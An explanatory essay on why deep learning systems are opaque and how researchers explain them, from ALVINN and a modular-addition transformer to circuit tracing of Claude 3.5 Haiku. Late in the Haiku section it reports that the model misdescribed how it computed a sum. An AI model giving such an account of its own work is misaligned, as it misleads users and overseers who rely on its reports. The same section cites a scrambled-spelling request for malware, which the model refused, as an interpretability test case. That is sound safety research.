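# The Opacity of Deep Learning Systems and Public Access to AI Methods

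## What opacity means and to whom a network is opaque

Deep learning builds software from artificial neural networks, which are webs of simple arithmetic units. A network's behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which an automatic procedure sets by working through examples. Programmers write the procedure and choose the examples, but nobody writes the rules by which the finished network turns an input into an output. Such a system is opaque to a person who cannot tell why it produces its outputs. Some of this opacity comes from the way networks compute, and some comes from organisations that keep their data, code or weights private. Publication can remove only the second part.

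### A network that steered by the grass

An early and well-documented case is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which steered a vehicle from camera images. Dean Pomerleau built it around 1990 as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. His doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), describes a version that learned from a two-mile stretch of divided highway and then drove on its own for about four miles. When it came to a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge, it swerved and the safety driver had to intervene.

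The cause was the absence of grass on the bridge. Along the training stretch, the left edge of the image had shown only grass. The further left the vehicle sat, the larger the dark triangle of grass in the upper left corner, and the more the vehicle needed to turn right. The triangle's size predicted the correct steering direction so well that training had given heavy weights to those corner pixels and little weight to the middle of the road.

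Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a 2016 article that draws on Pomerleau's memories, places the training on city streets and credits the discovery to extensive testing of the network's responses to images. Pomerleau's thesis is the more reliable source. It confirms that he ran tests, in which the steering error more than doubled on images with a guardrail where the grass should have been. It adds that he also drew the network's weights as pictures, in which the upper corners stood out. Neither account suggests that anyone spotted the fault before the vehicle swerved.

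Because Pomerleau knew the cause, he also knew what to repair. Adding random speckle to the training images, a common remedy, had made the steering worse because it hid the thin lane markings but left the big patch of grass visible. So he added and removed whole shapes, mostly near the edges of the image, until the edges were no longer a reliable guide. The retrained network crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles.

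### What training changes, and what the weights leave open

Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* gives the dimensions of one version of ALVINN. The computer shrinks each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels, giving the network 960 inputs. Every input connects to each of five "hidden" units, and every hidden unit connects to 30 output units, which stand for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The network therefore has 4,950 connections, each with its own weight. A hidden unit multiplies every pixel value by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and squashes the sum into a fixed range. The output units do the same with the five results, and the vehicle steers in the direction where the output activity peaks.

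Training changes only the network's weights. While a person drives, the computer pairs each image with the person's steering direction. An algorithm called back-propagation then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would bring the network's output closer to the driver's choice, and adjusts the weight accordingly. After about 50 rounds of training on a changing set of 200 images, which took roughly five minutes of driving, the network could steer on its own. This procedure doesn't assign a meaning to any weight or record why it changed.

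Pomerleau therefore had every number in the network and could recompute any output, but his thesis shows that this explained little about why the network steered as it did. In one network with four hidden units, two of them worked against the correct steering direction for almost every position of the road and seemed useless. He found that they suppressed wrong answers only when he measured their effect on a wrong direction. Another network had trained on a road without left turns. Its weights gave little sign of a problem, but when Pomerleau tested it on roads at many positions and angles, he found that it inhibited the correct response whenever the road called for a left turn. The effect of one weight depends on the other weights and on the input images, so the full list of weights shows how the network computes an output but not which property of the road mattered.

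### Inference-opacity and training-opacity

The grass explanation had two parts. The weights and the tests showed that the network steered by the corner of the image, but Pomerleau had to know what the training road looked like to understand why it had learned to do so. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two corresponding kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* when experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* when they cannot say, on inspection, how its training data led to its weights.

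A language model with billions of weights is inference-opaque. Its owner could print out every multiplication behind an answer, but no reader could find the reason for the answer in the printout. To illustrate training-opacity, Søgaard imagines a network with only two weights. Anyone can follow its arithmetic, but if it trained on small batches of data in random order and nobody recorded the order, nobody can say how the weights got their values, since a different order might have produced different ones.

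Søgaard also asks which property of networks makes them opaque. He takes a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree (a chain of if-then questions), adds one property at a time and checks whether the model stays readable. It does with units that have no fixed meaning, with continuous values and with nonlinear functions, but not when it grows very large, since no one can read a tree with a million branches. Size is therefore enough to cause inference-opacity, and sensitivity to the order of the data is enough to cause training-opacity. Søgaard admits he has no proof that size is the *only* source of inference-opacity. If it is, ALVINN suggests that the threshold is low, because its few thousand weights were already too many to read by eye.

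### Where opacity comes from

Søgaard's two terms concern the network itself. In 2016 Jenna Burrell drew a wider distinction that takes in the people around it, and *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, sets out her three sources of opacity:

- **Concealment.** The developer restricts the training data, the algorithm or other components to insiders. This is secrecy in the ordinary sense.
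- **Technical illiteracy.** The person looking at the system lacks the training to follow it.
- **Cognitive mismatch.** Machine learning optimises over a huge number of dimensions at once, in a way that does not break down into steps of human reasoning.

Secrecy alone can make a model opaque, as with COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in classing it as a black box because it is proprietary, although its documentation indicates that the model is not too complex to understand. Illiteracy and mismatch are harder to separate. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people who are competent to understand a model in principle may still be unable to do so because it has too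 many weights to go through.

Burrell separates the sources of opacity because they call for different remedies, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI governance. A court order could open COMPAS to inspection, but the same order served on the owner of a large network would produce, among other things, a very long file of numbers that are hard to interpret. That difficulty doesn't justify withholding the rest. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that people overstate the importance of technical opacity, since an organisation can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable model: the characteristics of its training data, the main design choices, how often it errs and about whom.

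*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) treats opacity as a relation between a system and a person, and sorts cases by who lacks knowledge. Under *shallow* opacity, the affected person does not know how the system reached its output, but the institution that uses it could find out. A typical example is a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided". Under *standard* opacity, the experts do not know either. *Deep* opacity is opacity that no expert could remove even with the best efforts. Müller's examples come from data protection, where nobody can guarantee that a data set is anonymous because nobody can know what future methods, or a combination with another data set, will extract from it. This idea is narrower than the name suggests, and even a perfect understanding of the network would not remove this kind of opacity.

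Müller first describes standard opacity as a limit on what experts can know "even after research", but a page later as something that an expert analyst may be able to overcome. The difference matters for a network like ALVINN, which was opaque on inspection, as Søgaard's test requires. After one graduate student worked on it for some weeks or months, it was no longer opaque, at least in its use of grass. Whether the same holds for much larger networks is an empirical question.

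### Five positions from which to look

Whether a network is opaque to someone depends on what they can see of it, and what would make it clearer depends on what they want to know.

| Person | What they typically see | What they need explained |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, who trains the model | Weights, code, training data and whatever training records survive | Why the model fails, so as to repair it |
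| Deployer, who puts the model to use | Inputs, outputs and the developer's documentation; the weights only if it runs the model itself | Whether the system is reliable for this job, and what to tell customers about its outputs |
| Affected person, about whom someone uses an output to decide | The decision, and sometimes not even that software played a part | Which facts counted, and how to contest or change the result |
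| Outside researcher | Whatever the developer releases | Whether the developer's claims hold, and how such networks work |
| The public | Published documents and news reports | Whether those who build and use the system act in the public's interest |

One person can hold several of these positions. Pomerleau was both developer and deployer, and by the magazine's account he was also at the wheel on the bridge. A bank that rents a model from another company is much worse off, because it must give its customers reasons but may know little more about the model than they do. Needs also differ within a single deployer. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists engineers who want to troubleshoot odd behaviour and managers who have to justify outputs to clients.

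The person affected by a decision usually has the least information about the system, despite having the most at stake. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) names tenant screening, loans and insurance claims as settings where decision-makers have little incentive to take the subject's side, and notes that developers and deployers sometimes use a system's black-box nature to escape liability. The usual arguments for telling affected people less are that they would game the system to get outcomes they do not deserve, and that competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both can happen, and propose giving different audiences different information. Error rates, for instance, can go to everyone, because they do not help people game or copy the system.

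Current transparency practices seem to suit builders best. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build with it and 56 who work on AI policy. Among the builders, 53% thought that existing practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 28% of users and 49% of the policy group. The policy figure deserves less weight because the researchers recruited that group largely through their own contacts. The researchers did not set out to survey people whom a system had turned down, and a user who has chosen to open a chatbot is not an affected person in the sense of the table.

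What an outsider can see also depends on the level of access. With *API access*, people use a model through its owner's servers and see only inputs and outputs. With *open weights*, anyone can download the model's weights, but usually not the training data or the full training recipe. A *fully open* model comes with its weights, data, code and recipe. Experiments are needed to show how much more outsiders can explain at each level. Many companies release far less than a fully open model would include, and Smith and colleagues note that some do not even disclose a model's size and architecture.

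### Mechanism, prediction and justification

People who ask why a system did something may want different kinds of answer. One explanation of the swerve at the bridge is mechanistic. Strong connections ran from the upper corner pixels to the hidden units, so a pale barrier in place of dark grass made the steering output wrong. Another kind of answer is a prediction that this network will steer badly wherever something other than grass borders the road on the left. Pomerleau could have learned that from test images alone, without examining the weights. A third kind would justify the decision by giving a good reason for it, but there is none here because a driver ought not to steer by the edge of the grass.

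Prediction is enough for some purposes. Doboszewski and Elder, who write about astronomers' use of machine learning to make images of black holes, argue that scientists can establish that an opaque method is reliable without examining its inner workings, much as people trusted microscopes before they understood them. They require the method to give the right outputs consistently within a specified range of circumstances, and other methods to provide independent checks. Both conditions mattered for ALVINN, which drove tolerably for four miles before it left the range of circumstances it could handle. The independent check was a human who could still take the wheel.

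Knowing that a system is reliable does not tell an affected person why it decided as it did. Müller argues that a customer who asks why a bank rejected their credit card application wants reasons and not just causes. EU data-protection law gives some right to an explanation. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) goes further, arguing that a system's authority over people is defective, however accurate the system is, if they cannot see its governing logic in terms they understand. This does not really contradict Doboszewski and Elder, because an algorithm that produces images of black holes does not make decisions about people.

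But a respectable justification can still misdescribe how a decision was made, and people are as prone to giving such justifications as machines are. Søgaard imagines a doctor whose patients with sleep apnoea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When the next patient with bushy eyebrows complains of shallow breathing at night, the doctor diagnoses sleep apnoea and may sincerely cite the breathing, even though the eyebrows made the difference. Nobody can replay the doctor's reasoning to check, but someone with the right access can replay a network's computation and test whether the reasons a bank gives its customer had anything to do with the refusal. The customer cannot run that test with only the bank's letter.

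## A small network explained in full: modular addition

Someone who can replay a network's computation can sometimes work out all of it. The best-known example is a network that adds whole numbers modulo 113, meaning it adds them and keeps the remainder after division by 113. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained the network themselves for *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), so they had its weights, its training data and all the code. They knew what the network computed because they had set the task, but they still had to discover how it computed the answer.

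### The network and its late success

The network is a one-layer transformer, a much smaller version of the networks behind language models. Its input is a, b and an equals sign. An *embedding* table turns each number into a list of 128 values. An *attention* layer then combines the values for a and b, a layer of 512 hidden units processes the result, and the output weights turn it into a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The network's answer is the one with the highest score. The network has about 227,000 weights, some 46 times as many as ALVINN.

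Only 12,769 questions are possible (113 times 113). The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest for testing. Training reduced the *loss*, a number that falls as the network gives more probability to the right answers. It also included *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test questions climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. Networks trained on 60% or more of the questions generalised without this delay. Memorising the training answers would not have enabled the network to answer the test questions, so by the end it must have contained some general method.

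### Addition by rotation

The method Nanda and colleagues found turns addition into rotation. Let p be the modulus, and let k, called the *frequency*, be a whole number between 1 and p−1. Each number n corresponds to the angle 2πkn/p on a circle. Let x and y be the angles for the two inputs a and b, and z the angle for a possible answer c.

1. The embedding table supplies the cosine and sine of x and of y.
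2. The attention layer and the hidden units combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, following two identities from school trigonometry: cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and sin(x+y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. The output weights hold cos z and sin z for every possible c. They compute cos(x+y) cos z + sin(x+y) sin z, which equals cos(x+y−z), or cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because p is prime, that happens only when a+b−c is a multiple of p, so the right answer always gets the top score.

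Take p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1. The two inputs sit at about 154 and 257 degrees, with cosines of −0.901 and −0.223 and sines of 0.434 and −0.975. The identities in step 2 give a cosine of about 0.62 and a sine of about 0.78 for the summed angle. Those are the coordinates of 51 degrees, where the number 1 sits. Step 3 then gives these scores:

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
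|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, which is only 0.0015 below the right one. Changing k changes which wrong answers come close but does not widen the gap. The probabilities that the network assigns depend on the differences between scores, so with a single frequency it would have to multiply its scores by about 6,500 to put the right answer ten points ahead. That would take large weights, which weight decay keeps shrinking.

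The trained network adds up the scores from five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 times 8 is 112, almost a full turn. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the two scores nearly cancel. All five cosines equal 1 only at the right answer. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.59.

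Step 2 is the hard part for a network because it requires multiplying a value that depends on a by one that depends on b, which a weighted sum cannot do. Nanda and colleagues traced part of the multiplication to the attention layer. Each of the layer's four "heads" divides its attention between a and b, then multiplies the embedded values by those shares. In every head, the share for a followed the difference between a wave in a and a wave in b, both at the same frequency. Two heads multiplied these waves by embedded waves of the same frequency, which gives products of the kind used in the identities. The other two mostly made the embedded values larger.

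### Testing the explanation

Any correct method of addition would give the right answers, so the researchers had to show that the network's weights carry out this one. They began by applying a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the embedding table. A table of arbitrary values would contain all 56 possible frequencies, but this one contained only six of noticeable size, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula built from waves of one frequency. The weights between the hidden units and the scores reduced almost entirely to ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores.

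Waves like these could still be a side effect of some other computation. The researchers tested this with *ablations*, in which they switched off or replaced parts of the network and measured the effect on performance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the scores had been making performance worse. Replacing the 433 hidden units with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. When the researchers erased the ten patterns from the output of the hidden units, the network did worse than an even guess among the 113 answers.

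The team repeated the training from four other sets of random starting weights. Each run produced the same algorithm, but with a different set of three or four frequencies.

### Why training finds such a solution

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not discover the wave method just because a network can use it to add. To study how their network learned the method, Nanda and colleagues took copies saved at different stages of training and measured how well each did with only the five final frequencies and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers without using the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400, the wave method grew steadily, although performance on the test questions stayed poor. The memorised answers faded and test accuracy jumped only after that. The sudden change in the network's behaviour therefore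 resulted from a gradual change inside it. The measurements do not offer advance warning, however, because researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and apply them to earlier stages afterwards, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

Weight decay seems to have driven the change. The wave method gets the training questions right with smaller weights than memorisation does, and the researchers' networks never made the change without weight decay or a similar constraint. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains where the waves come from in a simpler network without attention. The random starting weights of a hidden unit amount to a mixture of all the frequencies. Training strengthens them all, but the frequency that starts out large and well aligned between the unit's input and output weights outgrows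 the others, which weight decay then removes. The random start therefore determines which frequencies the network uses. This research has reduced training-opacity as well as inference-opacity, though the proofs cover a simplified version of the network.

Nothing in this training procedure favours a network that people can read. The loss depends only on the outputs, and weight decay depends only on the size of the weights. Two networks with the same outputs and equally large weights therefore score the same, even if people can read only one of them. The network trained on addition modulo 113 turned out to be readable because its compact solution used mathematics that people had known for about two centuries.

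This network is easy to read partly because weight decay favours simple solutions, but small weights and legibility do not always go together. Nanda and colleagues also tried replacing weight decay with *dropout*, which switches off hidden units at random during training. Some of the resulting networks were more than 99.95% accurate, yet their embedding tables did not reduce to a few clean frequencies. They also tried a penalty that encourages networks to use fewer hidden units, but it never led to grokking.

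In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small transformers to add modulo 59. Among the networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The test for circles was strict, and the other networks may use methods that someone could work out, but the researchers left most of that analysis for later work.

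### The Clock and the Pizza

Even the networks with circles did not all seem to add in the same way. Zhong and colleagues call the rotation method the *Clock*, and they found a second method, the *Pizza*, which finds the midpoint of the points for a and b on the circle. The midpoints for all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so identifying the line gives the answer. The Pizza avoids the Clock's awkward multiplication, because averaging is a simple sum and finding the line requires little more than absolute values, which hidden units can easily compute.

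The Pizza works less well when a and b lie almost opposite each other, because their midpoint then falls near the centre, where all the lines meet. Its score is the Clock's score, cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), multiplied by |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|, which is close to zero for such pairs. In the example modulo 7, the sums 4+4, 3+5 and 2+6 all have the answer 1. The Clock gives that answer a score of 1 each time, while the Pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. Using several circles makes up for the weak spots of each one.

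The researchers used the extra factor to tell the methods apart. They fixed one network's attention to give both inputs equal weight, and its scores depended on the difference between a and b. When they isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in that network's scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. A standard transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues studied did not show this dependence. Networks with stronger attention tended to use the Clock, those with wider layers tended to use the Pizza, and some may have combined the two. A user who saw only the final answers could not have told which method a network used, because both kinds of network were always right.

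The algorithm a network learns can matter more in tasks with unlimited possible inputs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs if they have learned different algorithms.

Two papers from largely the same team have since argued that the Clock and the Pizza have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about recovering a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Many numbers leave one of these remainders, but only 10 leaves both. A network's frequencies work similarly but less exactly. Each narrows the answer to a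 group of candidates, and the right answer is the one in every group. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the researchers confirmed this growth in Clock, Pizza and plain networks.

On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, much as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. This is compatible with the 2023 findings, because the number of algorithms counted depends on how detailed the description is. In the second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined hundreds of trained networks, as well as the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. At the first layer of hidden units, the Clock networks had the same disc-shaped arrangement as the Pizza networks, with midpoints spread across the inside of the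 circle. They go further than the first paper and conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise naturally in practice.

If this is right, the evidence for waves and for the final cosine scores still holds, but the account of how a network computes the scores from the waves needs to be revised. The experiments used addition modulo 59, so they did not directly test the network trained on addition modulo 113. Even so, researchers with full access to some of the simplest networks in the field still disagreed about an intermediate step almost three years after the original explanation.

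### What the explanation took

Nanda and colleagues needed the weights to find the algorithm and run the ablations, and saved copies of the network from the training run to reconstruct its history. They could test the network on every possible question and already knew every right answer. The work also took a lot of manual effort. In 2025 McCracken and colleagues still could not explain why adding an embedding table or an extra layer cuts the number of frequencies from about half the modulus to a handful, or say how many hidden units each frequency requires.

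A language model's developer also has the weights and can run ablations, but lacks most of the other advantages. Nobody can list all the texts that a language model might receive, and most of them have no formula for the right continuation. The addition network solves its task with one *circuit*, a set of connected parts that together perform an identifiable computation. Larger models have many circuits and often represent several features in the same units, which researchers call *superposition*. Language models may also be harder to compress. A few cosines can replace 227,000 weights because modular addition has a short description, but much of what a language model must store, such as names and dates, does not.

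According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), current methods give only partial explanations of language models, and only for processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues left open whether all the sophisticated behaviour of large models has an explanation that people could understand. They found it relatively plausible that researchers would recover parts of the mechanism and understand them by analogy with small networks.

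## A developer looks inside its own model: Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported on its efforts to understand Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lightweight model in its commercial range, released the previous October. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described a method for tracing how a language model arrives at an answer, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Haiku. The two largely overlapping teams had the model's weights and could record or change the values inside it. They reported satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found the share hard to measure precisely.

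### Three features in two neurons

The natural parts to study in a language model are its hidden units, which researchers call *neurons*. But many neurons seem to be *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) uses very small networks to show that this can work well as long as few features are present at once.

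Suppose a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in two neurons. The two neurons' values can be treated as coordinates in a plane, and each feature can have its own direction in that plane, 120 degrees from the other two. Feature A then sets the neurons to 1 and 0, B to −0.5 and 0.87, and C to −0.5 and −0.87. If several features are present, their values add up. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each neuron's value by the feature's matching coordinate, adds the two products and replaces any negative result with zero.

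| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when only one feature is present. When A and B are present together, they interfere, and each reads at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the later layer receives the same signal as when none are present.

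This interference causes few errors if the features are rare. If each of the three is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on only about 0.03% of inputs. A network that gave each neuron a single feature and dropped the third would go wrong on 1%. If each feature were present half the time, superposition would lose its advantage because both designs would go wrong on half of all inputs.

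The table also shows why single neurons are hard to read. Neuron 1 has the value −0.5 for both B and C, so we can't tell from that neuron alone which of the two is present. Real language models have many more neurons, which leaves room for a huge number of directions almost at right angles to one another. Any two features therefore interfere much less than they do here.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

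If features lie along directions, researchers need a way to find those directions without knowing the features in advance. In the example, a plot of the two neurons' values over many inputs would show most of the points along three lines running out from the centre. Researchers use a *sparse autoencoder* to look for such lines in spaces with far more dimensions. It is a small extra network that turns a list of neuron values into a much longer list, then rebuilds the original values from the longer one. Nearly every entry in the long list is zero, because training penalises activity there as well as errors in the rebuilt values. Each entry then tends to stand for one direction, and researchers work out what the direction means by reading the texts that make the entry active.

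An autoencoder describes the values at one place in a network, but not how the network computes with them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda pointed out in 2024 that an autoencoder feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. Tracing a circuit through all of them either produces a result too large to manage or mixes up what holds for one input with what holds in general. Dunefsky and his colleagues instead used a *transcoder*, which imitates a whole layer of neurons. It takes the layer's input and learns to produce the same output, but with many more units, only a few of which are active at a time.

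Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one. For layer ℓ, let x be the input, y the output of the real neurons and a the list of feature activations. The transcoder computes

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here W_enc and W_dec are the transcoder's weights, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and y, summed over the layers, plus a penalty for active features. For each feature, the penalty is λ · tanh(c · d · a), where d is the size of the feature's output weights, and λ and c are settings the researchers choose. Because tanh levels off at 1, each feature's penalty hardly grows once the feature is clearly active, so the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active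 features.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each *token* (a word or piece of a word). Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so it missed a good deal of what the real neurons did.

### From a prompt to a graph

The transcoder is only a stand-in for part of the model. The researchers use it to explain one answer at a time:

1. They swap the model's neurons for the transcoder's features. This gives them a *replacement model*, which keeps the original attention layers.
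2. They run the original model on the prompt and copy its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. They hold these patterns fixed and add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the features failed to reconstruct. The output now matches the original exactly, but only for this prompt.
3. They calculate how much each active feature adds to the input of each later one. With attention fixed, this is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between the two. An activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3, for example, add 0.6. The features and these contributions form the *attribution graph*, which runs from the words of the prompt to the next word of the answer.
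4. A program removes the parts of the graph that have little influence on the answer, because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The usual settings remove about nine in ten nodes and lower the share of behaviour explained by 20%.
5. The researchers label the remaining features and group those that play similar roles.
6. They suppress or activate groups of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

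The last step is necessary because matching outputs do not prove that the replacement model works the same way as the original. The Clock and Pizza networks gave the same answers using different algorithms.

In one of the simpler prompts, Haiku has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answers Austin. It could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence or combined two facts. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku uses both the two-step path and a shortcut.

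The interventions supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento.

Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic, however. The technique fixes the layers up to a chosen point at values the researchers set, so effects on features before that point must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers. Ameisen and colleagues add that they usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layer where the effect was largest. In more systematic tests, their predictions were reasonably good for a few layers after a change and much worse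 in later layers.

The method also showed that the model planned rhymes in advance when writing couplets, whereas the researchers had expected it to improvise until the last word and then pick one that fitted. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different second line that ended in "habit".

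The researchers then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the next line ended with that word in 70% of cases. They found such features in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, the model may not have chosen a rhyme in advance, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The researchers could check addition more closely, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot when each feature was active. For 36 + 59, the graph contains several parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. Another determines the last digit. In that path, a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to features for sums ending in 5. The number nearest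 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs an intermediate step like this because a single feature can only add separate contributions from the two numbers and become active when the total is above zero. If f(a, b) is that total, then f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4), since both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to be positive, but then at least one term on the right would also be positive, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

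When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The estimate of the sum's size was unchanged, but the last digit was now the one that comes from adding 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

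The addition-table feature was also active in text with no plus sign. In a list of academic references, it helped the model predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

This looks quite different from the rotations in the modular addition network, but the two may be related. Kantamneni and Tegmark found waves in language models' representations of numbers and evidence of a Clock-like method. Ameisen and colleagues cite this work and suggest that their features may be high- and low-precision versions of that method. As with the Clock and the Pizza, the algorithm researchers find depends partly on how they divide the network into parts.

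Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is a valid way to reach the answer. But when the researchers traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same estimate-and-last-digit features as before, so the reply misdescribed how the model had computed it.

According to the researchers, the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to add through adjustments to its weights that nobody described in words. A user who saw only the conversation would have had little reason to doubt the explanation, because it described the method children learn at school and the answer was right.

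### What the method missed

The published examples are cases where the method succeeded, and Lindsey and colleagues say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the two papers, a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. The transcoder also has to be trained beforehand.

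Error nodes mark some of the gaps. They affect other parts of the graph, but nobody can interpret them or trace where their values come from. In the successful examples, enough of the path ran through readable features for the researchers to follow it. But when they tried a request for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, which Haiku refused, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features for refusal but not what had activated them.

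Attention was a bigger problem. The graphs show what information moved from one token to another, but they don't show why it moved, because the method copies the attention patterns. One prompt mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later broke off after the word "Aunt". The graph traced the continuation "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it left out the key step, in which attention went back to that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. Older methods had already explained this behaviour in small models.

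The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph linked the answer "B" to the text after the letter B, but left out the step that had singled out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further by hand and found three features that seemed to mark correct answers, but they could only guess at much of the rest.

Sometimes an inactive feature helps explain what the model does. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default but suppressed by features for familiar names. When the model makes something up about a person, part of the cause can be that the features for being unable to answer were inactive. The graphs normally leave out inactive features, and finding the relevant ones means searching among tens of millions.

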